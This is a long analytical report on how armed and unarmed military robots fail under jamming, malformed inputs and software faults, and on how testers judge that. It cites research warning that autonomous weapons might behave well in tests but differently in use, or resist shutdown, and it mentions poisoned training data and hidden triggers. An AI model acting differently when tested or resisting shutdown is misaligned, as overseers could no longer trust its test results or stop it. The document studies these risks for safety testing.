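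The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) called the demonstration successful. It described a test of robustness, measured by whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connected. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) came closer to addressing how robots fail, describing a trial of vehicle behaviour under attack that would identify and resolve vulnerabilities. The two releases attribute the same two sentences to different Australian officials, Shane Canney and Peter Shoubridge, so those remarks are better read as an agreed message than as one scientist's assessment.

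Neither government published a pass mark, the number of runs, the strength of the attacks or the vulnerabilities that the teams found. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* (2024) noted that the official statement it received didn't elaborate on the types of vehicle. Outsiders can't tell whether any vehicle stopped safely, wandered off or drove on at speed. The trial could easily have produced useful figures. If five vehicles each made four runs under attack a day for twenty days, they would complete 400 runs, enough to support an upper limit below 1 per cent on the rate of dangerous failures if none occurred. But even full results would provide little evidence about how gun locks or legged robots behave under attack.

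### Lost links in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more experience with robots losing their links, though little of it comes from controlled tests. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said that a ground robot without its control channel "either stops or enters an uncontrolled state", according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. He didn't explain "uncontrolled state", which could mean that the robot keeps following its last command or only that nobody can steer it.

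Most of these machines aren't learning-enabled robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) states that uncrewed ground vehicles are mostly still remotely operated and need a constant control link. Few of their missions involve shooting. In one Ukrainian brigade with a dedicated robot battalion, about 19 in 20 robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. For these robots, the main dangers of a lost link are a collision or a casualty left in the open.

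A robot that stops safely can still put people in danger. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a former member of an American bomb-disposal team recalls that lost communication was the most common cause of its mission failures. When the robot lost contact, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. A test that ended when the robot stopped would record a graceful failure and miss the danger to the team leader.

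One remedy is to replace the radio with a cable. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) reported that Brave1 tested seven models of ground robot with fibre-optic control in April 2025. Jamming didn't affect them, but they stalled when their cables caught on debris and plants. An army that buys such robots still has to test what they do when the cable breaks. Another remedy is to make the robot less dependent on its operator. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering. It followed a route that troops had scanned beforehand, so a useful next test would be to change the route, for example by adding a crater, while jamming the link.

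Overall failure rates don't help much in judging how robots handle lost links. A Ukrainian officer cited in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, but he blamed Russian drones and rough terrain. Jamming may have contributed to some of those losses by leaving robots stationary where drones could hit them.

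The large number of missions in Ukraine could make up for the lack of controlled tests. Ukrainian forces carried out more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026 and 31,398 in October (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*). If one mission in ten lost its link, October provided about 3,140 cases. If none of those led to a dangerous runaway, they would support an upper limit of roughly 1 runaway per 1,000 lost links. Establishing the same limit on a range would take about three weeks of continuous testing. The cases come from many models and aren't independent, so the true limit would be higher and would differ between models. To calculate it, units would have to record how long each link was down, how far the robot moved in that time and, if it was armed, whether its weapon was locked.

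## Tests with malformed inputs and software faults

Even without jamming or imitation of its radio signals, a robot can fail if a message arrives intact but contains something its software can't handle. Such a message can come from an attacker, a worn sensor or a careless operator. Testers therefore send the robot bad inputs and deliberately break parts of its software to see how its legs and gun respond.

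### How fuzz testing works

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means feeding a system large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see how it fails. A program called a fuzzer generates an input, often by altering a valid one, then runs the system with it and checks for a bad outcome. If the input reveals something new, for example by reaching code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further inputs from it.

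Keeping the useful inputs makes fuzzing much faster. Suppose the patrol robot's software accepts a message only if the first four bytes match a fixed sequence, and it checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average. A fuzzer that detects when a guess matches one more byte, and then changes only the next byte, needs about 4 × 256 tries, or roughly 1,000. It can then look for faults in the code that runs after the check.

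*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, notes that fuzzing needs no explicit specification of how the system should behave. Fuzzing without one works for ordinary software, where a program crash is almost always bad, but it isn't enough for a robot.

### Why a robot needs a different judge

An oracle is the rule testers use to separate good outcomes from bad ones. One that checks only for program crashes would often misjudge the patrol robot.

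| Program | Robot | Crash-only oracle | Safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the bad message | Continues its patrol | Pass | Pass |
| Crashes | Sits down with its gun locked | Fail | May pass |
| Crashes | Keeps running on its last motor command | Fail | Fail |
| Keeps working | Walks into a wall at full speed | Pass | Fail |

The software crash that ends in a safe stop is still a bug, since an enemy could use one message to halt every robot running that software. The tester should count it as a failure to maintain the robot's minimum remaining function, not as a forbidden act. Missing the collision with the wall is the oracle's more serious mistake, because a fuzzer that detects no software crash may discard the input that caused the collision.

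A better oracle for the patrol robot would measure its speed, posture, position and gun lock after every input. It would also have to keep measuring long enough to catch delayed failures. A program usually crashes soon after it receives a bad message, but a robot with a corrupted map may walk normally for ten minutes before it reaches the wrong street.

### Failure path testing

Fuzzing is one of several techniques that the US Department of Defense groups under failure path testing in its 2025 guidebook. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or other unwanted result. Testers deliberately create the conditions for such a path and check whether the system handles them in a controlled way.

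The guidebook lists invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, program crashes, shortages of memory or processing power, lost database connections, out-of-range values, security weaknesses and race conditions. A race condition is a fault that depends on timing, for example when two parts of a program change the same record at almost the same time. The next table applies some of these faults to the patrol robot, with invented pass conditions.

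| Fault | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | Send a speed order of minus 4,000 | Rejects the order and logs the error |
| Slow network | Delay every order by 3 seconds | Locks its gun and slows to 1 metre per second |
| Memory shortage | Fill the main computer's memory | Fallback controller sits the robot down |
| Program crash | Halt the walking software in mid-stride | Fallback controller sits the robot down without a fall |
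| Race condition | Send "stop" and "resume" almost together | Stops |

The guidebook recommends that testers check error messages, logs, graceful degradation, and recovery mechanisms such as retries and fallbacks, and that they automate the tests and repeat them after each code change. Automation is particularly useful for race conditions. For example, if a race condition makes the robot ignore one stop order in 500, a tester who presses the stop button 50 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the fault. An automated test that sends 10,000 stop orders overnight should trigger it about 20 times.

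Elsewhere in the guidebook, the department recommends a test interface that can alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override control algorithms. It also recommends recording the software's internal state, which can help testers tell whether a coding error, poor training data or a broken sensor caused a failure. The interface would be useful to an enemy, so the army has to remove or disable it before issuing the robot, and then repeat some tests on the version soldiers will use.

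The department admits that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult and that simulating the faults may require special equipment. Tests can raise false alarms or miss failures that don't appear immediately. Another weakness is that much of the guidance would suit an office database equally well. It mentions user experience and clear error messages but not motors or weapons, and the only further reading it suggests is a general software engineering textbook. A team that followed it literally could confirm that the patrol robot had logged an error correctly without checking whether its legs had stopped.

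### Early fuzzers for robotic vehicles

Researchers have built fuzzers with oracles for physical behaviour, mainly for drones and small ground vehicles. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* describes RVFuzzer (2019), which changes a vehicle's control settings and looks for unstable motion. The goal is to find unsafe settings that the software should have refused. Instability is a useful sign of trouble, but checking for it alone would miss a robot that walks steadily into a crowd.

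PGFuzz, which Kim, Ozmen and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks whether a vehicle obeys written policies on safety and function. *SAFLITE* (2024), a later project that uses large language models to pick out promising test inputs, reproduces one such policy. The policy allows a drone to release its parachute only if the motors are armed, the drone isn't climbing or in either of two acrobatic flight modes, and it is above a minimum height. An army could write a pass criterion in the same form, such as "if the operator's link is dead, the gun is locked". But the fuzzer can find violations only of rules that somebody has thought to write.

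### ADGFuzz

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ADGFUZZ*, began by examining ten years of bug reports for ArduPilot, a popular open-source program that steers drones, aeroplanes and ground vehicles. Of 207 relevant defects, 58 came from assignment statements, the lines of code that calculate a value and store it. Such lines often turn physical formulas into code, and programmers can easily leave something out.

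The fuzzer ADGFuzz traces which stored values depend on which others, and uses similarities between names to guess which of the vehicle's inputs affect those values. This matters because the drone version alone has more than 4,000 settings and simulation variables, plus 164 commands. The fuzzer tries related inputs together during a simulated mission, favoring groups that seem likely to reveal bugs.

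The oracle detects three outcomes: an aircraft falls to the ground, a vehicle keeps moving away from its next waypoint, or the software goes two seconds without signalling that it is still running. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment for 24 hours and found 87 distinct bugs, 78 of them previously unknown.

| Vehicle | Falls to the ground | Leaves its route | Software crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
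| Multi-rotor drone | 14 | 6 | 40 | 60 |
| Aeroplane | 14 | 2 | 38 | 54 |
| Ground vehicle | Not applicable | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| All, counting shared bugs once | 26 | 15 | 46 | 87 |

By this count, 41 of the 87 bugs had direct physical consequences. The team reproduced 45 of the 87 on a real drone, aeroplane and ground vehicle, and the other 42 depend on settings that exist only in the simulator. The 45 cover all three outcomes, so the figure isn't a count of bugs that made a real vehicle fall or go astray. According to the paper's abstract, developers had confirmed 16 bugs for fixing, but the introduction describes the 16 only as under consideration.

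Of the three vehicles, the ground vehicle is most like the patrol robot, and 35 of its 42 bugs were software crashes. Whether those are graceful failures depends on what the wheels do after the software stops, which the two-second rule doesn't measure. The patrol robot could travel 6 metres in those two seconds. An army using a similar fuzzer should add the vehicle's movement after a crash to the oracle.

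Some of the bugs would also produce a misleading mission score. In one simulated case, a bad setting made a delivery vehicle travel at four times its intended speed and pass its stops without reaching them properly, but the software estimated progress partly from elapsed time and recorded every delivery as complete. In another, two settings within their documented limits were harmless separately but together made a drone lose a motor and fall, so a tester who varied one setting at a time would have missed the bug.

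Someone must change the vehicle's settings to trigger most of these bugs, so they are less alarming than a fault that a stranger could trigger by radio. An attacker with that much control could order a drone to land instead. Wang and colleagues reply that an obvious order is easier to detect and block than a slightly wrong setting. A soldier could also enter the wrong setting by mistake, and the robot would fail in the same way.

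Only 8 of the 87 bugs ADGFuzz found matched those PGFuzz had disclosed, but this comparison doesn't show how many of PGFuzz's discoveries ADGFuzz would miss. A version of ADGFuzz that chose inputs at random found 34 bugs in the drone, 31 in the aeroplane and 25 in the ground vehicle, more than half of the full version's total in each case. This random version found mainly software crashes, so the more careful search seems most valuable for finding physical failures.

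### Flaws that cause no crash

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, looked for flaws that don't directly crash the program. Unlike a typical fuzzer, their system, IMF, starts with a suspected flaw instead of a random input. One AI agent reads related pieces of code and proposes a possible failure. Another writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and a third reads the log to judge whether the predicted failure occurred.

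The team tried it on ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot. The agents proposed 428 flaws, but the team's checks removed 235 that couldn't be confirmed or ruled out in a simulator because they involved equipment such as winches, grippers and camera mounts. Of the remaining 193, the log-reading agent rejected 46. Two experts then rejected 40 more and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 previously unknown flaws.

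| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Mishandled commands or values | 57 |
| Parts of the software hold inconsistent information | 29 |
| Software departs from the communication standard | 11 |
| Software fails to enforce a safeguard | 8 |

Several of these flaws would directly affect a controlled stop. In one, a race condition sometimes made a drone switch to its holding mode after a pause order but keep flying towards its next waypoint. A tester who checked only the reported mode would have recorded a successful stop. In another, the autopilot would accept a no-fly zone added during a mission but continue along a route that crossed it. A ground robot with the same flaw could walk into a market that its operator had just placed off limits.

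Liang and colleagues also measured how much the oracle matters, using 50 logs, half of which contained a real flaw. When the log-reading agent was told what failure to look for, it found 19 of the 25 flaws and raised 3 false alarms. Without that information, it found 18 but raised 11 false alarms. An older detector that relied on patterns of speed and acceleration found 4 flaws and raised 15 false alarms. A general search for odd movement is therefore a poor substitute for stating in advance what the robot must not do.

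The team found all 105 flaws in simulation. The 235 suspected flaws it set aside are a warning for anyone testing an armed robot. A simulator may show that the software accepted a "lock" command but not whether the bolt moved, so tests of that kind need a real gun mount.

Other projects fuzz different parts of a machine. *SafePlanner* (2026) varies the behaviour of surrounding traffic to find hazardous decisions by the planning software of the Baidu Apollo driving system. In *Correlation-Guided Fuzz Testing for Aviation GNSS Receiver*, Haag, Prun and colleagues (2026) test satellite navigation receivers with real hardware in the loop, and plan to add controlled jamming and spoofing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* describes a fuzzer that supplies false but plausible sensor values, such as a wrong distance to an obstacle. Such values are especially useful for testing a robot that already rejects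 obviously implausible ones.

### A false battery reading

A plausible false reading can also cause damage slowly. Wu and Rodriguez (2026), in *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, simulated such a reading in a crewed military vehicle on silent watch, with the engine off and the sensors and radios running on a battery.

The battery holds 24 kilowatt-hours and starts 80 per cent full. The mission fails if the charge falls to 20 per cent, so the vehicle has 14.4 kilowatt-hours to use. To last the planned 45 minutes, it can draw no more than 19.2 kilowatts on average. As the charge reading falls, a power controller cuts less important loads such as climate control. The simulated attack added 50 percentage points to the reading from the tenth minute to the fortieth, which delayed those cuts.

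| Case | Endurance | Critical demand met | Cost of unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.0 minutes | 100% | 0.021 |
| Attack, no defence | 42.9 minutes | 95.2% | 0.053 |
| Attack, detector and fallback | 45.0 minutes | 100% | 0.045 |

The cost in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and gives critical loads ten times the weight of the others. The undefended vehicle lost 2.1 minutes, or just under 5 per cent of its endurance. The attack did not affect a separate low-voltage protection, which probably limited the loss.

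The attack was well hidden in some ways, because the voltage stayed within its safe range and the undefended vehicle had no alarm. The defended vehicle compared the reading with a charge calculated from the power drawn, and it raised an alarm after five seconds, the shortest time its settings allowed. This detector missed errors below about 4 percentage points, but those errors reduced endurance by less than 2 per cent. An attentive crew might also have noticed the larger error. At the model's basic load, the battery would be about 69 per cent full after ten minutes, so the attack would push the reading to its 100 per cent ceiling while the engine was off.

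For errors between about 4 and 45 points, Wu and Rodriguez give an approximate formula for the endurance lost, in hours:

(*b* − 0.04) × *S* × *E* ÷ *P*²

Here *b* is the error as a fraction of full charge, *S* is the load that the controller should have cut, *E* is the battery's capacity and *P* is the average power drawn. With an error of 0.30, a delayed cut of 2 kilowatts and an average draw of 20 kilowatts, the loss is 0.26 × 2 × 24 ÷ 400, or 0.031 hours, which is just under two minutes. An error of more than 45 points completely disables the protection based on charge.

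Detecting the attack early wasn't enough by itself to save the mission. When the fallback cut only 20 per cent of the less important load, the vehicle still failed after 44.5 minutes. Cutting 40 per cent or more let the vehicle finish, but cutting all of that load raised the cost to 0.056, slightly worse than having no defence. Testers should therefore vary the strength of the fallback as well as the attack. Wu and Rodriguez chose illustrative values and ran everything in simulation, so their results don't predict how a real vehicle would perform.

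A false battery reading could be more dangerous on the patrol robot, which needs power to sit down. If the reading is too high, the battery may die in mid-stride, before the fallback controller starts. The robot's reserve for a controlled stop should be larger than the biggest error that its detector can miss. A tester can check this by connecting an independent meter to the battery, raising the reported charge a little at a time, and recording whether the robot still sits down before the battery runs out.

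### The Pentagon's cyber testing manual

American policy on such tests changed in February 2026, when the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Department of Defense) put Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), into effect. The manual applies to all the department's systems, including prototypes and modified older equipment, so it covers walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which Manual 5000.101 excludes. Under the manual, testers should consider poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model, which are also a danger when an enemy captures a robot.

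Testers must measure how well a system prevents, detects, contains and recovers from the loss of functions critical to safety or the mission. A function is safety-critical if its failure would directly cause a mishap in either of the two highest severity categories. The patrol robot's gun lock and ability to stop would both qualify. Tests must include poor and interrupted communications, several weaknesses exploited at once, and physical effects that spread between parts of a system.

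The manual forbids testers to leave out a component or change the test plan merely because they know the component will fail. This rule helps in studying failure. Without it, a manufacturer might ask to skip a weak radio until the next version, and nobody would learn what the robot does when that radio crashes. Programmes must also plan and pay for test articles that they can restore or throw away, so that a destructive test doesn't ruin the only prototype.

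Testers can skip the early stages of an attack with what the manual calls a white card. For example, if the opposing team can't break into the patrol robot's computer, the testers can give the team access and study what happens next. This lets them test the robot's response to a break-in separately from its ability to prevent one. Otherwise, a robot with a strong outer defence could finish its tests without anyone having seen it fail.

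Fuzzing appears in the manual only as an example of a software check and as a tool for finding hidden triggers. The Department of War doesn't specify the number of inputs, the running time or the oracle. It requires contractors to account for safety and hazards when they test machines with physical effects, but leaves the details to each programme.

The manual's limit on recovery time is the time the mission allows, which may be long. A patrol might tolerate ten minutes without its robot, but a robot that keeps running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.8 kilometres in that time. The pass criterion's much shorter limits for the legs and the gun must therefore still apply, however long the software takes to recover.

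## Should the way a robot fails decide whether it passes?

The pass criterion for the patrol robot rejects a robot for certain kinds of failure, however well it performs otherwise. An army that wants its robots to keep fighting under attack may find this too strict, while campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that some weapons should be illegal whatever their test results. The case for the criterion rests on four premises:

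- Attackers will cause some failures that nobody can prevent.
- Failures that happen equally often can differ greatly in the harm they do.
- An army can specify behaviour that limits this harm, and a tester can observe it.
- A robot's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour against a real enemy.

If all four are true, testers can find out before a war whether a robot's failures are likely to be disastrous. The conclusion that a robot should have to fail acceptably to pass also assumes that an army should refuse a robot that does severe harm it could have avoided without giving up too much. Few people would reject that in general, and they disagree mostly about what would have to be given up.

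### Failures that nobody can prevent

Manufacturers can remedy some known failures. A cable defeats radio jamming, a second position sensor can expose a false signal, and a patch closes a software flaw, but no patch will stop four soldiers with a net. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss on adapting civilian research for armies, points out that an adversary can also look for exactly the conditions that testing left out. In the earlier example, nine dangerous combinations could remain even after 3 million clean trials.

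The premise can hold even if each individual failure is preventable. The army has to plan for failures until someone can show that the robot has none left.

An army also has to divide its money between preventing failures and making them less harmful. Suppose the patrol robot fails in 100 of every 1,000 attacked patrols, and ten of those failures are catastrophic. A better radio would halve all failures, leaving 50, of which five would be catastrophic. For the same price, a better gun lock would leave 100 failures, of which only one would be catastrophic. The lock would prevent four more catastrophes than the radio but leave 50 more failed patrols, so an army that looked only at mission success would buy the radio.

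### When stopping costs lives

It is hard to deny that robots can fail equally often but cause different amounts of harm, since one of the two robots with equal scores fired into an ambulance. The military objection is that testers often misjudge the harm by treating a halt as harmless.

Sofia and colleagues write that safety engineers traditionally favour "fail-stop behaviour", in which a machine halts when it meets conditions its makers have not validated. The researchers accept this for many civilian machines, but argue that in war and crisis management it is often better to continue with reduced functions because "inaction can itself be a mission failure". The only danger to people they mention in this argument is in crewed aircraft, where a loss of function could be catastrophic. They give no example of a ground robot killing someone by halting, but it is easy to construct one.

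Suppose a wounded soldier has a 10 per cent chance of dying if a stretcher robot takes him straight to the aid station. If the robot halts under jamming and troops have to fetch him, the chance rises to 40 per cent. If it carries on without its operator, with a 5 per cent chance of an accident that kills the soldier, his overall chance of dying is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. Carrying on is better for him unless the chance of a fatal accident exceeds one in three. People living along the route might prefer the robot to halt, since an accident could also hurt them and they don't benefit from the rescue.

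A similar calculation could favour keeping a gun in operation if it protects troops from drones. It is much less likely to favour this on a routine patrol, where the army may lose only a few hours of observation if the robot halts.

The objection therefore supports the premise that some failures do more harm than others, because if stopping can kill, a count of failures is even less informative. But it refutes the idea that graceful failure always means stopping. Testers should record both the harm stopping would do in the robot's actual mission and the harm carrying on would do.

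Sofia and colleagues propose that software should adjust how much risk a robot accepts while it operates, with different modes before, during and after a mission. This is reasonable for walking speed, or for the position error a robot will tolerate before it stops. It would be dangerous for a gun, because an enemy could make the situation look desperate and so cause the software to relax the limits on firing. The army would have to fix the most permissive setting in advance so that testers could check how the robot behaves at that setting.

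The same white paper calls for "cautious by default" fallback behaviour when human control lapses, and for machines that can abort a mission on their own when communications fail. Its argument is therefore compatible with a controlled failure, as long as the army doesn't demand an immediate halt everywhere.

### When the robot misreads its surroundings

A tester can observe most harm-limiting behaviour with a sensor on the firing circuit and cameras beside the range. Specifying that behaviour is harder, because the safest response may depend on surroundings that the robot misreads. For example, a robot that sits down on a road obstructs traffic. To avoid this, it has to recognise the road, but the attack that made it stop may also have blinded its camera.

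Suppose one stop in ten happens on a road. A robot that always sits down where it is will make 10 dangerous stops in every 100. Engineers could instead program it to leave any road before sitting, but it might then sit on a road it hasn't recognised or leave a safe spot that it mistakes for a road. If both mistakes are equally dangerous and the robot misjudges its surroundings 5 per cent of the time, it will make 5 dangerous mistakes in every 100 stops. If smoke raises the error rate to 20 per cent, it will make 20, twice as many as the robot that always sits down where it is.

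On these assumptions, the more complicated rule is safer only if the error rate is below 10 per cent, which is the share of stops that happen on roads. If an unnecessary walk is only a tenth as dangerous as sitting on a road, the rule is safer until the robot is wrong slightly more than half the time. The army therefore needs to measure the error rate under attack and estimate the harm from each kind of mistake before it can choose a safe state.

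A commander could also choose the response before the mission, when he can study a map without interference. He might tell the robot to sit down at once in a field but keep walking for ten seconds on a bridge. The robot would then depend less on its camera, although a false position reading could still make it apply the rule for the wrong place.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, notes that we can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context usually matters far more. A test certificate should therefore name the setting it covers. A robot that has passed on an empty airfield still needs a separate test before it patrols a street.

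Locking the gun depends much less on the surroundings than stopping the legs does. A locked gun won't shoot anyone on a road, in a field or in a market, though it may leave troops unprotected if they rely on it against drones. An army can therefore make the lock an absolute condition of passing for most robots while its engineers are still working out where a robot should stop walking.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in war

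Colijn and Podar argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably in the field. One reason is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training, for example when soldiers start wearing different uniforms. They also warn that a system might behave well in tests but differently in use, or resist being shut down.

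The white paper supports these warnings with invented scenarios and gives no trial results. Many of the scenarios involve software that pursues a goal, so they are more relevant to a robot that plans with a large language model than to a walking controller. Drift is a more ordinary problem and could affect any robot with a trained image classifier.

These problems cast more doubt on a mission success score than on a test of a separate gun lock. New uniforms don't affect two switches in a firing circuit, and software can't override a lock that it has no means of opening. If results from the range don't reliably predict performance in war, the army has more reason to rely on simple parts that it can test thoroughly. But this argument covers only the lock, so if the robot locks its gun when a learned model detects an attack, the tester also has to examine that model.

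Sofia and colleagues write that validating a model only under normal conditions provides "no evidence" of how it behaves when an adversary is present. They suggest adapting OpenSBT, an open-source program that automatically searches for situations in which a driving system fails. Engineers have used it to test automatic emergency braking in simulation. For a military drone, it could search for the jamming or false signals most likely to push the drone outside its safe limits. Sofia and colleagues present this as a possible use and give no results from a military system.

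### The sanctuary objection

A test can correctly predict how a robot will respond to an attack but leave the army with a wrong estimate of how often that response will occur. Robot A from the earlier example sat down in 30 of 100 jammed patrols, so an enemy who learns about this response can stop about 30% of the robot's patrols by jamming all of them.

The enemy then has an easy way to create a sanctuary, an area where the robot can't harm him. The robot's own safety rule takes it out of action, so he doesn't have to destroy it or deceive it in any complicated way. The more reliable the safe state is, the more reliably this tactic works.

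Burak Oktenli raises this objection in his Modern War Institute article and gives two replies. First, he argues that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and communications, and that "full authority under degraded evidence does not defeat electronic attack". Second, he proposes a "degraded-mode floor", a set of functions that designers would choose before the mission and that the weapon would keep when it loses permission to fire. It would still navigate and relay data, and it might also follow a target, move to a better position or return to a set area. It might even keep permission to fire at some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while other targets would require fresh confirmation from outside.

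The value of this floor depends on the robot's job. The next table gives three examples.

| Job | What the robot can do with its gun locked or absent | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies | Deliver them, if it can navigate alone | Little more than a delay |
| Watching a street | Record what happens and report later | Time before anyone receives the warning |
| Shooting down drones | Track the drones | A chance to attack the troops below |

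The floor answers the objection well for supply robots. It helps a sentry less, because a sentry can't relay data over a jammed radio. If the jammer blocks radio for 500 metres in every direction, a robot near the centre walking at 1 metre per second needs more than eight minutes to get far enough out to report. The patrol robot's pass criterion wouldn't allow this, because it requires the robot to sit down within 30 seconds and switch off its leg motors. To let the robot leave the jammed area, the army would have to relax that requirement and test the extra movement.

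A gun that defends troops against drones clearly needs to keep more than the ability to watch. Oktenli's suggestion that some targets could remain eligible is more useful. Losing the radio link cuts off the operator but doesn't necessarily impair the gun's radar or camera. If both show a drone approaching over an empty field, the evidence for firing may be as good as it was before the jamming. His first reply is therefore stronger when an attack affects the sensors than when it affects only the link.

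An enemy could also exploit an exception for drones, for example by using a decoy to draw fire towards a village. Testers should treat each exception as a separate firing permission and apply the same strict conditions to it.

Maintaining a sanctuary also puts the enemy's jammer at risk. If it transmits continuously, troops may be able to find and destroy it. A jammer that transmits in bursts is harder to locate, which is one more reason to restore firing permission slowly.

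If the gun stayed unlocked under attack, an adversary would instead have a reason to cause an incident deliberately. Gallego warned in his letter to the Pentagon that an incident with an autonomous weapon could lose American forces their access to bases or airspace in other countries. A commander whose robots lock their guns may lose a street for an hour, but a massacre could lose his country the use of an air base for years.

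The minimum requirement is therefore enough for most robots that carry loads or observe, but not for weapons that protect people by firing quickly. For those weapons, the army has to decide which targets they may still fire at during an attack and accept the risk of letting them fire.

### Continuing an attack after the link fails

Safety engineers use "fail-safe" to mean that a system fails without causing harm, while the draft Senate bill on autonomous weapons uses it for mechanisms that allow manual control. Some weapon designers instead plan for a lost link by building software that can finish the attack on its own.

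Wood and colleagues list "last mile targeting" as a use of AI in weapons with limited autonomy and in those that lose their connection to a human operator. One example is the Ukrainian quadcopters that can attack without a human in the loop. The unit that launches such a drone would see the software as a safeguard, because jamming no longer makes the mission fail, but for a civilian near the target the safe response to jamming would be to call off the attack. If a contract requires only "fail-safe behaviour on loss of link", the buyer could therefore expect the drone to continue its attack while the manufacturer expects it to abort, or the reverse.

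Much depends on what the operator approved. Suppose he selects a tank and the link fails when the drone is 300 metres away, flying at 20 metres per second. It will arrive 15 seconds later. If it is still following the same tank within the limits he set, it is carrying out his decision, and Directive 3000.09 would probably allow it to finish. But a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover 24 metres in that time, so the operator can't know who will be beside the tank when the drone hits it. If the drone loses the tank and switches to another vehicle, nobody has approved that target.

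Calling off the attack has risks too, because a drone with a live warhead still has to come down somewhere, and a crash in a village may do more harm than a strike on a tank in a field. Testers should cut the link at different distances from the target and count four outcomes separately: the drone hits the approved target, hits something else, comes down safely, or comes down where it could hurt people. In some runs, they should also move the target behind an obstacle and bring out a different vehicle on the other side.

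The fortiss white paper recommends that humans keep authority over lethal force. A manufacturer of last-mile software could reply that a human had already authorised the strike. The disagreement is then about how long that authorisation lasts without a working link. An army can settle it only by writing a time limit, a distance limit and a permitted target into the requirement.

### Human Rights Watch's case for prohibitions

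Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. It wants rules on testing and design to help keep the remaining autonomous weapons under human control. In its review of Directive 3000.09, it criticises the Pentagon for adopting regulations without these prohibitions. It argues that "never engaging targets", which the directive rejects as a goal, may be the right outcome for a prohibited weapon.

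Many objections to autonomous weapons have nothing to do with reliability. A report summarised in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds that weapons that apply force based on sensor readings would contravene human dignity and the rights to life, privacy and remedy. Human Rights Watch also points to obstacles to holding an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine he can't understand. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

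The patrol robot could complete a million patrols under attack without one unintended engagement and still kill the people its commanders wanted it to kill, with software choosing each of them from camera images. A criterion about failures doesn't cover harm from a weapon that works as intended. Human Rights Watch can therefore accept all four premises and still hold that a robot that passes should be illegal.

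Human Rights Watch does value predictability and control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), it told United Nations talks that a weapon's effects must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable for human control to be meaningful. Its September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), supports limits on targets, time, area and the number of engagements, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Testers can measure several of these. Deactivation has the same weakness as the stop button, so the weapon also needs to lock itself when its link fails.

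Human Rights Watch also criticises the directive's wording on tests. In 2023, a promise of "sufficient confidence" replaced the 2012 promise to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures. The newer wording is more accurate, because tests can provide only statistical confidence, but it gives no figure, so an official can call almost any level of confidence sufficient.

Another of its criticisms concerns the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, which affects what a tester counts. In 2012 the term meant force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend as targets. It now means force "against" them. If the patrol robot hits a drone and its bullets continue into a house, the old wording covers the damage, but the new wording may not. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new wording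 is broader in one respect, because it also covers a burst that is fired at the wrong person and misses. The list of forbidden acts should include both cases.

### The defence officials' case

Officials assume that the United States may need autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that Directive 3000.09 allows the department to develop and field them "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law". Garamone (2023) adds in the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use them with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. In this view, people remain responsible after the weapon is switched on, and testing gives commanders a sound basis for deciding when to use it.

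The officials also prefer "judgment" to "control". One told campaigners that the department had dropped some references to control because the word raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the fullest case for testing. It argues that the Pentagon has long fielded advanced technology successfully, but that AI adds problems such as decisions nobody can explain and sensitivity to training data. It recommends involving testers and operators early, when errors are cheapest to fix, and turning broad principles into measures that testers can assess. One such measure could be the time a robot takes to lock its gun.

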